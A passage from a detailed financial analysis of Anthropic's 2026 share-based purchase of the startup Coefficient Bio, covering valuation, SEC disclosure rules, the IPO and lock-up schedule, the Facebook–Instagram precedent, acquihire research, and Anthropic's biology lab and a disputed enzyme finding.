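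The higher price in May doesn't prove that February's price was fair, because investors may have been too optimistic in both months. In that case, even the $909 million was inflated. Only Anthropic's profits over many years can settle that. But the theory also requires sellers who accept overpriced shares because they can sell them early, or because they care more about the headline than the shares' later value. Dimension may have liked the headline because it was raising a fund, but it couldn't count on selling the shares early.

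Of the four reasons, keeping the staff best explains the payment in shares, but only for the staff's half. The tax saving is an additional reason. Dimension may also have wanted Anthropic shares, which most investors had difficulty buying. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s confidential S-1 signals summer AI IPO race could heat up fast*, called the competition for existing shares "rabid." A venture firm that expected Anthropic to keep growing had good reason to take the shares, particularly at February's price.

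### What a listing date is worth to the sellers

An expected IPO makes private shares easier to accept because the holder can plan when to sell them. Suppose an investor wants an extra 10% a year for being unable to sell. To that investor, $200 million of shares are worth $182 million (200/1.1) if they can't be sold for one year and $124 million (200/1.1⁵) if they can't be sold for five. On these assumptions, an IPO that shortened the wait from five years to one would be worth $58 million to Dimension, at no cost to Anthropic.

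The sellers couldn't have expected to sell on the first day of trading, because lock-ups typically last about 180 days. An IPO in early October 2026 would have let them sell around April 2027. The one-year wait under Rule 144 would have ended around then anyway, so the listing would not have let them sell legally much sooner. It would, however, have given them many buyers and removed the need for the board's permission to sell.

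Staff needed an IPO less than Dimension did. Anthropic had arranged a share sale for employees in February, and it could have arranged more if it had stayed private. Dimension, as an outside investor, had no promise of such a sale, and a venture fund eventually has to return money to its own investors. If the expected IPO affected the form of payment at all, it most likely did so by making Dimension more comfortable taking $200 million in shares.

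The prospect of an IPO also helped Anthropic, because sellers who expect to wait many years to sell their shares usually ask for a higher price or some cash. This doesn't mean that Anthropic timed the purchase to fit the IPO, which was still only a plan in March.

### Regulators and "cheap stock"

A buyer that issues shares shortly before an IPO is more likely to face questions about their value. A private company that pays employees in shares or options has to estimate what the shares are worth, usually with an appraiser's help. A low estimate reduces the reported cost of that pay. If investors pay far more in an IPO a few months later, the SEC may suspect that the company issued undervalued shares, which accountants call cheap stock.

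SEC staff commonly ask a company preparing for an IPO to explain how it valued its shares over the previous year or so. According to their *Financial Reporting Manual*, they may question unusually steep increases before an IPO. A company can explain an increase by pointing to new customers, better results or a higher chance of listing. If the explanation doesn't persuade the staff, the company may have to record a larger expense, and the correction can delay the offering. Underpriced options can also leave employees with an extra 20% federal tax.

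Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft filing for an IPO on 1 June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), two months after the Coefficient deal and days after a funding round at more than twice February's price. An appraiser valuing the shares in early April would have had to weigh the February price against the company's growth since then.

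If Anthropic recorded the shares at $259.14 each and the SEC's staff thought $400 was more realistic, the value of the 1.54 million shares would rise from $400 million to $617 million. If the half held by Coefficient's employees was still vesting, Anthropic would have to record about $109 million more in pay over the following years. Its revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 would easily cover that. However, the same correction would apply to the shares and options it granted to all its other employees that spring, which could cost far more.

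This may have given Anthropic mixed feelings about the reference price. Agreeing on $350 a share with Dimension would have meant issuing fewer shares, but a price negotiated with an informed investor would also have given the SEC evidence that the shares were worth more than February's price. If Anthropic had used a lower value for staff grants in the same month, it would have had to explain the difference. Companies can often do this by pointing to different share classes or restrictions.

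### Would Anthropic have had to publish Coefficient's accounts?

Investors in an IPO may need to know about a large company the issuer has just bought. Rule 3-05 of Regulation S-X, the SEC's rulebook for financial statements, therefore requires the buyer to publish the purchased company's audited accounts if the purchase is big enough. Size is measured by three tests, and the highest resulting percentage counts.

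| Test | Comparison for a buyer that isn't yet listed | Rough result for Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Price paid against the buyer's total assets | 3% or less |
| Assets | Target's total assets against the buyer's | 0.2% or less |
| Income | Target's profit or loss against the buyer's, with a second comparison of revenue where both have enough | Far below 20% |

At 20% or less, the buyer doesn't have to publish the accounts. Above 20%, it generally needs one year of audited accounts, and above 40%, two. A listed buyer uses the market value of its shares in the investment test, but a company preparing its first listing has no market value, so it uses its total assets. Anthropic therefore couldn't compare the $400 million price with its $380 billion valuation.

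The relevant assets are normally those at the end of the last full year before the deal, in this case 2025. Anthropic had raised $13 billion that September. If its total assets at the end of the year were only $13 billion, Coefficient's price would have been 3.1% of them. The price would have reached 20% only if Anthropic's assets were $2 billion or less.

The other tests give even smaller results. Coefficient probably had less than $20 million in the bank, or about 0.15% of $13 billion. A $10 million loss at Coefficient in 2025 would have reached 20% on the income test only if Anthropic had lost $50 million or less. Tully reports that Anthropic's sales in the last quarter of 2025 covered only about two-thirds of its computing costs, so Anthropic must have lost far more than that.

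The SEC also makes companies add up purchases that are individually too small to count, and requires disclosure if the total exceeds 50% on any of the tests. Coefficient and Stainless together cost roughly $700 million, which would exceed 50% only if Anthropic had less than $1.4 billion of assets. Bun and Vercept are very unlikely to have cost enough to push the total above 50%.

A different rule applies to the shares Anthropic issued. In Part II of Form S-1, a company must list the shares it sold without registration over the past three years, with the dates, the amounts and what it received for them. This rule has no size test, so the shares issued for Coefficient belong on the list. But companies often combine several purchases into one entry and leave out the startups' names, so a company can comply without revealing the price of any one deal.

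### What research says about IPOs and acquisitions

Economists have found a close link between going public and buying other companies. For *Initial Public Offerings* (2006), James Brau and Stanley Fawcett surveyed 336 US chief financial officers. Of these, 87 worked at companies that had completed an IPO, 37 at companies that had withdrawn one, and 212 at private companies large enough to consider one. Nearly six in ten gave high importance to creating public shares for future acquisitions as a reason to go public. It was the most popular reason on the list, ahead of establishing a market price for the company.

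Companies' behavior is consistent with what executives say in surveys. In *Going Public to Acquire?* (2010), Ugur Celikyurt, Merih Sevilir and Anil Shivdasani followed more than a thousand American companies that listed between 1985 and 2004. The newly listed companies bought other businesses faster than older companies in the same industries did. Acquisitions contributed about as much to their growth as research or spending on equipment. The companies paid for these acquisitions with cash from the IPO, money they raised afterwards, and their newly tradable shares.

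Making an acquisition soon after an IPO isn't necessarily good for investors. James Brau, Robert Couch and Ninon Sutton (2012), in *The Desire to Acquire and IPO Long-Run Underperformance*, studied 3,547 IPOs from 1985 to 2003. Companies that made an acquisition within a year of listing lagged similar shares by an average of 15.6% over the next three years, while the others outperformed by 5.9%. The companies that bought quickly may have differed in other ways, so the purchases didn't necessarily cause the gap.

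None of these findings applies easily to Coefficient, because they concern purchases made after a listing, or the hope of making them, and Anthropic bought Coefficient more than seven months before its own listing. The deal also weakens Brau and Fawcett's main reason for an IPO in Anthropic's case, because it showed that sellers would take the company's private shares. Anthropic's need for computing power, which cost far more than any startup it had bought, was a much stronger reason to list.

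### Facebook and Instagram

The best-known precedent for paying in shares just before an IPO is Facebook's purchase of Instagram, the photo-sharing app. Facebook (2012) announced the deal on 9 April 2012, less than six weeks before its shares began trading, and put the price at about $1 billion in cash and shares. Investors had valued Instagram at $500 million that month.

Facebook had already filed publicly for its IPO, so the terms of its Instagram purchase came out within two weeks. The price was $300 million in cash and about 23 million Facebook shares, according to the filing quoted in Benton Institute's *That $1B for Instagram?*. Fortune's *Facebook values itself at nearly $77 billion* (2012) subtracted the cash from the $1 billion price and divided the remaining $700 million by 23 million to get a reference price of $30.43 a share.

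Facebook also promised to pay Instagram $200 million if the authorities blocked the merger or either side ended the agreement after 10 December, as The Next Web's *Facebook promised Instagram $200 million if the acquisition gets whacked* (2012) reported. But the number of shares was fixed, so the sellers had no protection against a fall in Facebook's share price.

| Date in 2012 | Facebook share price | Value of 23 million shares | Total with $300 million cash |
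|---|---|---|---|
| April, announcement | $30.43 (implied) | $700 million | $1.00 billion |
| 3 May, first IPO price range | $28–35 | $644–805 million | $944 million–1.11 billion |
| 17 May, IPO price | $38 | $874 million | $1.17 billion |
| 2 August | $20.04 | $461 million | $761 million |
| 6 September, closing | About $19 | $437 million | $737 million |

For a few weeks, Instagram's sellers seemed to have done very well. Facebook raised its price range to $34–38 on 15 May (Primack 2012, *Facebook*) and sold its shares at $38. At that price, Instagram cost nearly $1.2 billion. eWeek's *Facebook closes devalued Instagram acquisition* wrongly gives that figure as the value of the April offer.

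Primack's article also reported that the Instagram closing would be delayed. Facebook had hoped to complete the deal by the end of June, but it was still waiting in August, when its shares had lost almost half of their IPO price. Fortune's *As Facebook loses value so does Instagram* (2012) pointed out that the delay was also reducing the annual return (IRR) that Instagram's investors could report. Their IRR had looked extraordinary in April because they had held their shares only briefly, the latest for just a few days. Dimension's IRR later looked extraordinary for the same reason.

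The last approval came on 29 August, under California's fairness procedure for share swaps. The California Department of Corporations (2012) found the terms fair to Instagram's 19 shareholders, even though Facebook's shares had by then lost more than a third of their April value. The deal closed on 6 September. eWeek noted that a floating exchange ratio, under which Facebook would have issued more shares as its price fell, could have brought the sellers closer to the original $1 billion. At $19 a share, they would have needed about 37 million shares instead of 23 million.

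The Next Web's *Final cost to Facebook to purchase Instagram 715 million* reports that Facebook's accounts showed an even lower purchase price, $521 million. This consisted of the $300 million in cash and 12 million shares for Instagram's outside investors. The other 11 million shares, worth $194 million, went to Instagram's employees and founders, who had to earn them over three years. Facebook left those shares out of the purchase price, as Anthropic would with any re-vesting shares.

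Before Facebook's IPO, SEC staff wrote to the company asking it to clarify that it would value the shares for Instagram at their fair value on the closing date, according to E-Commerce Times. The letters became public after the IPO. That is why the accounts didn't use April's price. Instagram also came much closer than Coefficient to the 20% limit in the size tests. The $1 billion purchase was about 16% of Facebook's total assets, which were $6.3 billion at the end of 2011.

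Facebook's purchase of Instagram looks like a better fit for Shleifer and Vishny's theory than Anthropic's deal does, but only over the first few months. The deal counted Facebook's shares at about $30, and five months later, in September 2012, they were worth $19. By the end of 2013 they had passed $54, so anyone who still held the 23 million shares Instagram's owners received had about $1.25 billion, not counting the cash. A judgment based on the September 2012 price would have been badly wrong 15 months later.

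Coefficient's sellers avoided the problem Instagram's had, because their deal closed months before the IPO and they already owned their shares when the price changed. They still had to wait to sell, and a poor listing could have hurt them just as much. Instagram's owners at least knew they would receive $300 million in cash, whereas no cash has been reported in the Coefficient deal.

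## What were the shares worth once Anthropic went public?

If Anthropic valued the shares at its February price, the $400 million in stock was worth about $1.28 billion at the IPO price in November and about $1.77 billion on the morning of 4 December. Coefficient's sellers probably couldn't sell any of their shares on either date. In Instagram's case, by contrast, Facebook's share price fell while the owners waited for their deal to close.

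### From the May round to the stock exchange

Anthropic's last private funding round, which closed on 28 May 2026, raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, two and a half times the February valuation. Forge lists most of that money at $589.01 a share, but about $5.5 billion at $20.93 or $50.48. Those two prices also appear in Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 rounds, so the investors who paid them in the May round were probably using rights they had agreed earlier.

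On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement. A company that files this way can answer the regulator's questions in private and drop the plan without showing its accounts to competitors. Anthropic said the step gave it "the option to go public" and did not give a price, size or date for the offering.

While the SEC was reviewing the draft, Anthropic split its shares. A Chinese news item, 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), reports that each Class A and Class N share became ten on 17 September. The split didn't change the value of a holding, and dividing earlier prices by ten makes them comparable with the IPO price. February's price becomes $25.91 and May's becomes $58.90, while the sellers' estimated 1.54 million shares become 15.4 million.

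Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, still without a price. On 10 November it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). The day before, an Anthropic representative had emailed bankers a version with about 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80, then emailed again to say those figures were incorrect.

Demand pushed up both the price and the size of the offering. On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above the range, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported. The offering grew to 980 million shares, and the underwriters, the banks that sell an IPO, used their option to buy another 147 million. Seven technology companies bought a further $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. According to Anthropic, the two sales totaled $119.5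 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold.

The $26 billion included $10 billion from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD that counted toward financing the two companies had already promised (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

Trading began on Nasdaq on Thursday 19 November at $111.50 a share. The shares closed that day at about $97, 17% above the offer price, and on Friday at $88.91. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the Nasdaq fell 10% that week. The following week, Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85, well under the offer price. They then recovered to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

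The latest price is $114.44, at 9:47 a.m. in New York on 4 December. The shares were down 5.45% after reaching a record $124.17 earlier that day, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). That percentage implies a close of about $121 the day before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives $119.68 as the 3 December close, but the article appeared three hours before trading ended.

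### How the October forecast fared

Anthropic didn't list in October. In September it was still expected to start marketing its shares as early as mid-October, according to Forge's *Anthropic IPO*. But a company that files confidentially must make its filing public at least 15 days before it begins presenting to investors. Anthropic did so on 26 October, so it could start no earlier than 10 November, the day it published its price range.

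The March reports were still fairly accurate. Bloomberg's sources had said "as soon as October," which is an earliest date, and The Information had correctly reported a fourth-quarter listing. The listing came seven weeks after 1 October, but the delay hardly mattered to Coefficient's sellers, who would have had to wait after an October listing too.

### Why the published valuations differ

Anthropic's filing gives no valuation, so each news outlet chose a share count and multiplied it by the share price. Before Anthropic priced the IPO, published valuations ranged from under $1 trillion to $1.45 trillion.

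The smallest count is shares outstanding, or shares that already exist. For the fully diluted count, Bot Mutiny adds about 1.77 billion shares that staff can buy with options and 1.07 billion that staff will receive from restricted stock units if they stay long enough. The table multiplies the final counts by the $83 offer price.

| What is counted | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares outstanding after both sales | 13.4 billion | $1.11 trillion |
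| The same plus options and restricted stock units | 16.2 billion | $1.35 trillion |
| The count implied by Axios' valuation | About 18 billion | About $1.5 trillion |

None of the reports breaks down the nearly 2 billion extra shares in the last row. Those shares may include shares from convertible notes and shares reserved for future staff grants, which investors often count in private rounds.

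The $1.5 trillion figure is nevertheless the right one to compare with the private valuations. May's valuation of $965 billion, at $58.90 a share, implied 16.4 billion shares. Adding the 1.4 billion new shares that Anthropic sold in November makes 17.8 billion, very close to the share count used to calculate the $1.5 trillion figure. Comparing $1.11 trillion with May's $965 billion would suggest that Anthropic had gained 15% in six months, when its share price had risen 41%.

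### What $400 million of shares became

Even a like-for-like comparison of valuations overstates what the sellers' shares were worth, because part of the increase was money from new investors, who received new shares in return. The sellers' stake shrank from 0.105% of the company to about 0.086%. The $1.5 trillion valuation was 3.9 times February's $380 billion, which would have made their shares worth almost $1.6 billion if their stake had not shrunk.

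Prices per share avoid the problem. The price rose from $25.91 to $83, a factor of 3.2, so the $400 million in stock became worth $1.28 billion. The next table shows the value of the same 15.4 million shares from the February round onward.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Value of the sellers' shares |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February, funding round | $25.91 | $400 million |
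| 28 May, funding round | $58.90 | $909 million |
| 10 November, price range | $70–78 | $1.08–1.20 billion |
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.28 billion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $1.72 billion |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | $1.37 billion |
| Low in the following week | $73.85 | $1.14 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.64 billion |
| 3 December, close | About $121 | $1.87 billion |
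| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | $1.77 billion |

The value of the sellers' shares rose by nearly $780 million between the low in late November and the record on 4 December, almost twice the company's purchase price, so any single figure for their value will quickly be out of date. Even the low was 2.85 times the February price.

These values were probably the same whether the sellers had received common or preferred shares, because preferred shares normally convert to common shares at an IPO.

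Dimension's half was worth about $641 million at the offer price. By 4 December it was worth $883 million, more than the $800 million Dimension had raised for its entire third fund. If Dimension invested between $4 million and $18 million in Coefficient, it had made about 36 to 160 times its money at the offer price. Dina reports that Menlo Ventures, which held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock, was among the firms set to make more than ten times their money.

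Dimension's internal rate of return (IRR) has fallen since April, even though its holding has gained more than $680 million in value. The IRR is an annual rate, and the gain is now spread over a longer period. Suppose Dimension invested $3.8 million on the day Coefficient was founded. By April, eight months later, it had about 53 times that amount, which gives the IRR of 38,513%. By 4 December, after 16 months, it had about 234 times its investment, and the IRR was 234^(12/16) − 1, or about 5,900%, a fall of 85%.

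The rise in the share price made leaving much more expensive for the staff. In the earlier example, a founder was due $40 million of shares, half at closing and half monthly over four years. After eight months, 40/48 of the second half would still be unearned, worth $16.7 million at the February price. At $114.44 a share, a founder who quit then would forfeit about $74 million. Nobody has published the actual re-vesting terms, but if they were anything like these, the shares had become a much stronger reason to stay than Anthropic could have planned.

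### If the reference price was not February's

All of these values assume that the two sides priced Anthropic's shares at $259.14 each, before the split. A higher price would have given the sellers fewer shares, so their stake would have been worth less at every later share price.

Some evidence suggests a higher price. Public, an investing app, estimated that Anthropic's shares were trading privately at $382 on 20 April, equivalent to $38.20 after the split. That would value the company at about $560 billion. But such trades were few, and Anthropic warned in May that it wouldn't recognize any that its board hadn't approved. Buyers may therefore have been paying extra for shares that were almost impossible to get legitimately.

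The price a large investor paid Anthropic directly may be a better guide. Later in April, Alphabet agreed to invest $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, the same as February's valuation before the new money. If Alphabet could still get the February price then, Dimension may well have got it a few weeks earlier.

The reference price could also have been lower than $259.14 if the sellers took common shares and negotiated a discount for them. The table includes a 30% discount to show the direction of the effect, though 30% was probably too large for Anthropic.

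| Reference price before the split | Basis | Shares after the split | Value at $83 | Value at $114.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $181 | February price less 30% | 22.1 million | $1.83 billion | $2.52 billion |
| $259 | February funding round | 15.4 million | $1.28 billion | $1.77 billion |
| $350 | February price raised for revenue growth | 11.4 million | $0.95 billion | $1.31 billion |
| $382 | Estimate of private trades, 20 April | 10.5 million | $0.87 billion | $1.20 billion |

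The main estimate would also hold if the two sides had agreed on a smaller dollar amount at the September 2025 price and Dimension had later revalued the shares at the February price, because the sellers would still have had 15.4 million shares. The February row looks most likely, but in every row the sellers more than doubled their money by the IPO.

### What the prospectus adds

The number of shares Anthropic issued for Coefficient, the value it recorded for the purchase, and the part it treated as staff pay have not been established. A prospectus might have given the share count, but no published account of Anthropic's prospectus quotes a figure for Coefficient.

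*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) goes through the 33 exhibits filed with the prospectus and lists no agreement to buy Coefficient. The exhibits include fourteen material contracts, among them equity plans, severance terms, two office leases, a credit agreement and a lease for chips. Companies have to file an acquisition contract only if the acquisition is material, so the absence of one for Coefficient suggests that Anthropic's lawyers thought the deal too small to require it. The absence doesn't show whether $400 million is the right figure.

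Two other parts of a filing like this could contain the answer. One is the list of unregistered share sales in Part II. An entry for about 15.4 million Class A shares in late March or early April would point strongly to the February price, while 11.4 million would point to $350. The other is the notes to the accounts for the first half of 2026, when the deal closed. They could show goodwill and the amount Anthropic paid in shares, although companies often report several small purchases as a combined total.

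Neither place would show $1.28 billion or $1.77 billion, because a buyer normally doesn't revalue the shares after the closing date. Convertible notes can be revalued later. Mowshowitz attributes an $80 billion paper loss in Anthropic's accounts to such notes, which the company had to mark up as its stock rose. The shares it issued to buy Coefficient rose just as fast but added nothing to the reported loss.

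### When the sellers can sell

Anthropic's lock-up releases shares in stages, instead of on the usual single date about 180 days after an IPO. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the schedule from the prospectus.

| Date | Shares released |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, for staff, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers who aren't founders |
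| 15 December | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January | 353 million |
| 2 February | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| Roughly every two weeks after each later earnings report | The rest, over about a year |

The restrictions cover about 15.5 billion shares, including options and other shares Anthropic hasn't issued yet. That is nearly every share that wasn't sold in the IPO, so Coefficient's sellers are almost certainly bound. Some holders sign a lock-up with the banks. Others got their shares under a contract with a "market standoff" clause, which stops them from selling for a time after a listing.

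Many of Anthropic's employees could sell shares on the first day, and seem to have done so. Dina puts early staff's sales at $25 billion, which would be most of the 315 million shares at that week's prices. Coefficient's staff were Anthropic employees by then, so the terms of the release may have covered them.

If Anthropic issued their deal shares without registration, though, Rule 144 also makes the sellers wait to sell them until about April 2027 or until Anthropic has been subject to public reporting for 90 days, whichever comes first. The 90 days began on 18 November, when the SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective, and end on 16 February 2027.

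The sellers could therefore probably start using Rule 144 on 16 February, two weeks after the last of the fixed releases. New share grants that the staff received on joining Anthropic may be easier to sell, because companies usually register their employee share plans around the time of an IPO.

A few existing shareholders sold 23.6 million registered shares earlier, in the IPO itself, for about $2 billion. None of the press accounts names Dimension as one of the sellers. The exhibits also include an investors' rights agreement, which often lets large shareholders demand that the company register their shares, but it isn't known whether Dimension is a party to it.

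How much Dimension can sell in February depends on how Anthropic divides each release among the holders. If everyone gets the same proportion, the four releases from December to February free 8.5% of each holding, and the release after the annual results brings the total to about 19%. As a newly listed company, Anthropic has until the end of March to file its annual report. By then Dimension might be free to sell around 1.5 million of its 7.7 million shares. At $114.44 each, they would bring in $171 million, close to the $200 million that Dimension's entire half was worth at the headline price.

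MarketWatch argues that the releases could push the price down, because the number of shares available to trade will rise from 1.13 billion to about 2.75 billion by 2 February. The argument is reasonable but easy to overstate, since the schedule is public and buyers can take it into account in advance. The shares rose by about a third in the two weeks after the article appeared, but the dated releases hadn't started by then, so the rise doesn't show how they will affect the price.

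Coefficient's sellers won't affect the price themselves, because all the shares from the deal would have been less than 2% of the 857 million Anthropic shares traded on the first day. Until February, their risk is that the price falls while they can't sell. A fall back to the November low would reduce the value of their shares by about $630 million from the 4 December level.

### Did the rise make the purchase dearer?

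Paying in shares has so far cost Anthropic's other shareholders about $1.36 billion more than paying in cash would have. The sellers hold stock worth $1.77 billion. If Anthropic had instead paid them $400 million in cash and issued no shares, it would have lost the cash and perhaps $11 million of interest.

That sum is 0.066% of Anthropic's value, which was around $2.06 trillion (about 18 billion shares at $114.44 each). A shareholder with $10,000 of Anthropic stock would have had about $6.60 more if the company had paid cash.

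Anthropic could easily have done without the $400 million. It already had well over $100 billion before the IPO, and it kept about $117 billion more from the November sales after fees, by Zinner's account. It has $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the twelve months from the end of September, but $400 million would cover only about two days of those. To replace the cash, it could have sold 4.8 million extra shares in the IPO, compared with the 15.4 million it gave for Coefficient.

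The later share price is a poor test of the Coefficient deal, because it would make every share that Anthropic issued early in 2026 look like a mistake. Forge lists $29.2 billion of stock sold at the February price, about 1.13 billion shares after the split, which were worth $129 billion on 4 December. The difference of roughly $100 billion doesn't make the February round a mistake, because buyers paid what they thought the company was worth then, and some of the later rise may have come from what Anthropic did with their money. The shares for Coefficient added only 1.4% to the $29.2 billion.

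It also matters whether the team's value grows along with Anthropic's. In a share deal, the buyer gives up a percentage of itself and hopes the purchase will add a larger percentage to its value. In February, when Anthropic was valued at 27 times revenue, the purchase needed to add about $15 million of yearly sales to be worth $400 million. That was roughly 0.11% of Anthropic's revenue at the time. By the IPO, the shares were worth $1.28 billion, and investors were paying about 22 times yearly revenue, based on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. To be worth the new amount, the purchase would need to add $57 million of yearly sales, which is nearly four times as much in dollars but only 0.085% of Anthropic's revenue.

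If the Coefficient team's work brings in sales that grow as fast as the rest of the company's, the rise in the share price has not hurt the other shareholders on this test. If the team's contribution is fixed, such as a tool that saves a set number of researchers' hours, the shareholders paid for it with shares that tripled in price. Had Anthropic paid cash, the team would have needed to bring in only $18 million a year in sales at the IPO multiple.

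Anthropic's managers couldn't have foreseen most of the increase. If Public's estimate of $382 a share was right, the shares were already worth about $590 million on 20 April, and a manager could have known that using February's price gave the sellers $190 million extra. The other $1.18 billion came later, from a funding round, two more quarters of growth and a successful listing that might have gone badly. Paying cash would have protected the other shareholders from overpaying in this way, but the purchase would still have cost them the full $400 million if Anthropic's shares had halved.

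The comparison could still reverse, but only if the share price fell below about $26.60, which is 77% below the price on 4 December. At $26.60, paying in shares would have cost the same as paying in cash.

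## Has the purchase delivered what was paid for?

Anthropic got fewer than ten people for its shares, so the purchase pays off only if they stay and do work that the company would not otherwise have done. By early December 2026, eight months after the deal, one of the four founders was reportedly leading Anthropic's drug discovery research. Anthropic had also opened a biology laboratory, bought a second biotech company and published results from six partners, but no public account credits any of this to Coefficient's team.

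### Do acquired staff stay?

Many employees of acquired startups leave soon after the purchase. J. Daniel Kim, a management scholar, studied purchases of American high-tech startups using Census Bureau records from 1990 to 2011 that link workers to their employers. About 33% of acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience, according to Somers in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*. The records covered 3,700 startup purchases, 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires, Kim wrote in Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*.

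New hires are prone to leave, so *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024) compares acquired workers with other new hires rather than with established staff. Kim told Knowledge at Wharton that these other hires had nearly identical profiles and that the same buyer had hired them in the normal way. The difference in departure rates therefore can't be due to bad employers, because both groups worked for the same companies.

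Kim (2020) argues in *Organizational Mismatch* that the gap exists because most acquired workers, unlike regular hires, didn't choose their employer, so more of them end up in a company that doesn't suit them. The gap was wider among high earners, which is a bad sign for a team as expensive as Coefficient's.

But the explanation fits only part of that team, because the four founders presumably had a say in the sale. The other two to five people may not have had one. Kim's data also come from a period when few startup employees had tens of millions of dollars at stake. Coefficient's founders probably do, if they have to earn their shares by staying.

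With so few people, even perfect retention would be weak evidence. If each employee who wasn't a founder had a 33% chance of leaving in the first year, the chance that none of them left would be 45% on a team with two such employees and about 14% on a team with five.

Losing a founder could do more damage than one would expect from these percentages. Kim gives the example of Hybritech, a San Diego biotech company that the drugmaker Eli Lilly bought in 1986. Former Hybritech people went on to Amylin, IDEC and Nanogen, which became Lilly's competitors. Coefficient's founders have already left one large employer to start a company, so they could plausibly do it again.

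### Why buy a company to get its staff?

*Acqui-hiring* (Coyle and Polsky, 2013) tries to explain why buyers pay a startup's investors when they could just offer its engineers jobs. This is most puzzling in California, where the law generally doesn't let employers stop staff from joining a competitor. The paper seemed to be the first academic work on the subject, according to Fortune's *Attack of the acqui hires* (2012).

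Coyle and Polsky's main answer is that engineers who abandon their investors break an informal social rule, and they may need investors again for their next startup. A purchase lets them leave on good terms. Coyle and Polsky add that the form of the deal makes it cheaper than it looks, partly because a sale can be taxed less than pay.

This applies well to Coefficient, since Dimension had invested in it only months earlier. The legal position differs slightly because Coefficient was based in New York, where courts have enforced some noncompete agreements. If the founders had signed one, buying the company would have removed that obstacle too.

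The division of the money fits less well. Coyle and Polsky found no settled rule in their interviews for splitting the price between engineers and investors, but they predicted that investors would come to expect their money back. If Dimension had only got its money back, it would have received perhaps $4 million to $18 million, its likely investment, and the staff would have shared the other $382 million or more. Dimension seems to have received about $200 million, far more than Anthropic should have needed to pay to keep an investor happy. Either Anthropic thought the company was worth buying as a company, or Dimension used its half-ownership to get far more than investors in an acquihire usually do.

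Anthropic may also have bought Coefficient Bio to keep its team away from a competitor. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) presents a model in which a company may buy a startup from a different market for this reason. Suppose a team would raise Anthropic's profits by $300 million if it joined, but lower them by $200 million if it worked for OpenAI. Anthropic should then be willing to pay up to $500 million.

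Benkert, Letina and Liu argue that this can do more harm with people than with patents. A company that buys a patent its competitor could use better can license it to the competitor, and both gain. A company doesn't own its employees, so it can only try to keep them from leaving, even if they would be more productive elsewhere.

Keeping the team from OpenAI, which was buying health and biology startups in 2026, probably explains only a small part of the price. That motive makes most sense when very few people can do the work, but many computational biologists had recently left just one company, Genentech, and no other bidder was reported. If the motive does explain some of the price, Anthropic could have got its money's worth without the team producing anything outsiders can see.

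### The laboratory and the disputed enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was running a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. It had formed the research group behind the laboratory that spring, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Coefficient's staff arrived at about the same time, but the timing doesn't establish that the two are connected. Coefficient worked on drug development, and a spokesperson said the laboratory was "not for drug discovery specifically," as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*.

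The group's first announced result was also far from Coefficient's field. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how Claude agents searched 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents picked out a family from very large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits next to a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of much gene editing, as an odd repeat of this kind.

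The enzyme search used about 950 agents and took 21 hours. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, so Bassi (2026) called their usefulness unclear in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*.

A dispute over credit followed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). The team had been studying the enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them,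 The New York Times reported in September.

The outcome of that dispute doesn't affect the case for buying Coefficient, because the enzyme can't be credited to the purchase. Yoon and colleagues' paper has six authors, including Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who ran Anthropic's life sciences work before the deal, and none of them is a Coefficient founder. Press accounts never named Coefficient's other employees, so one of them could have helped, but nothing public suggests it.

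### Designing proteins with Claude

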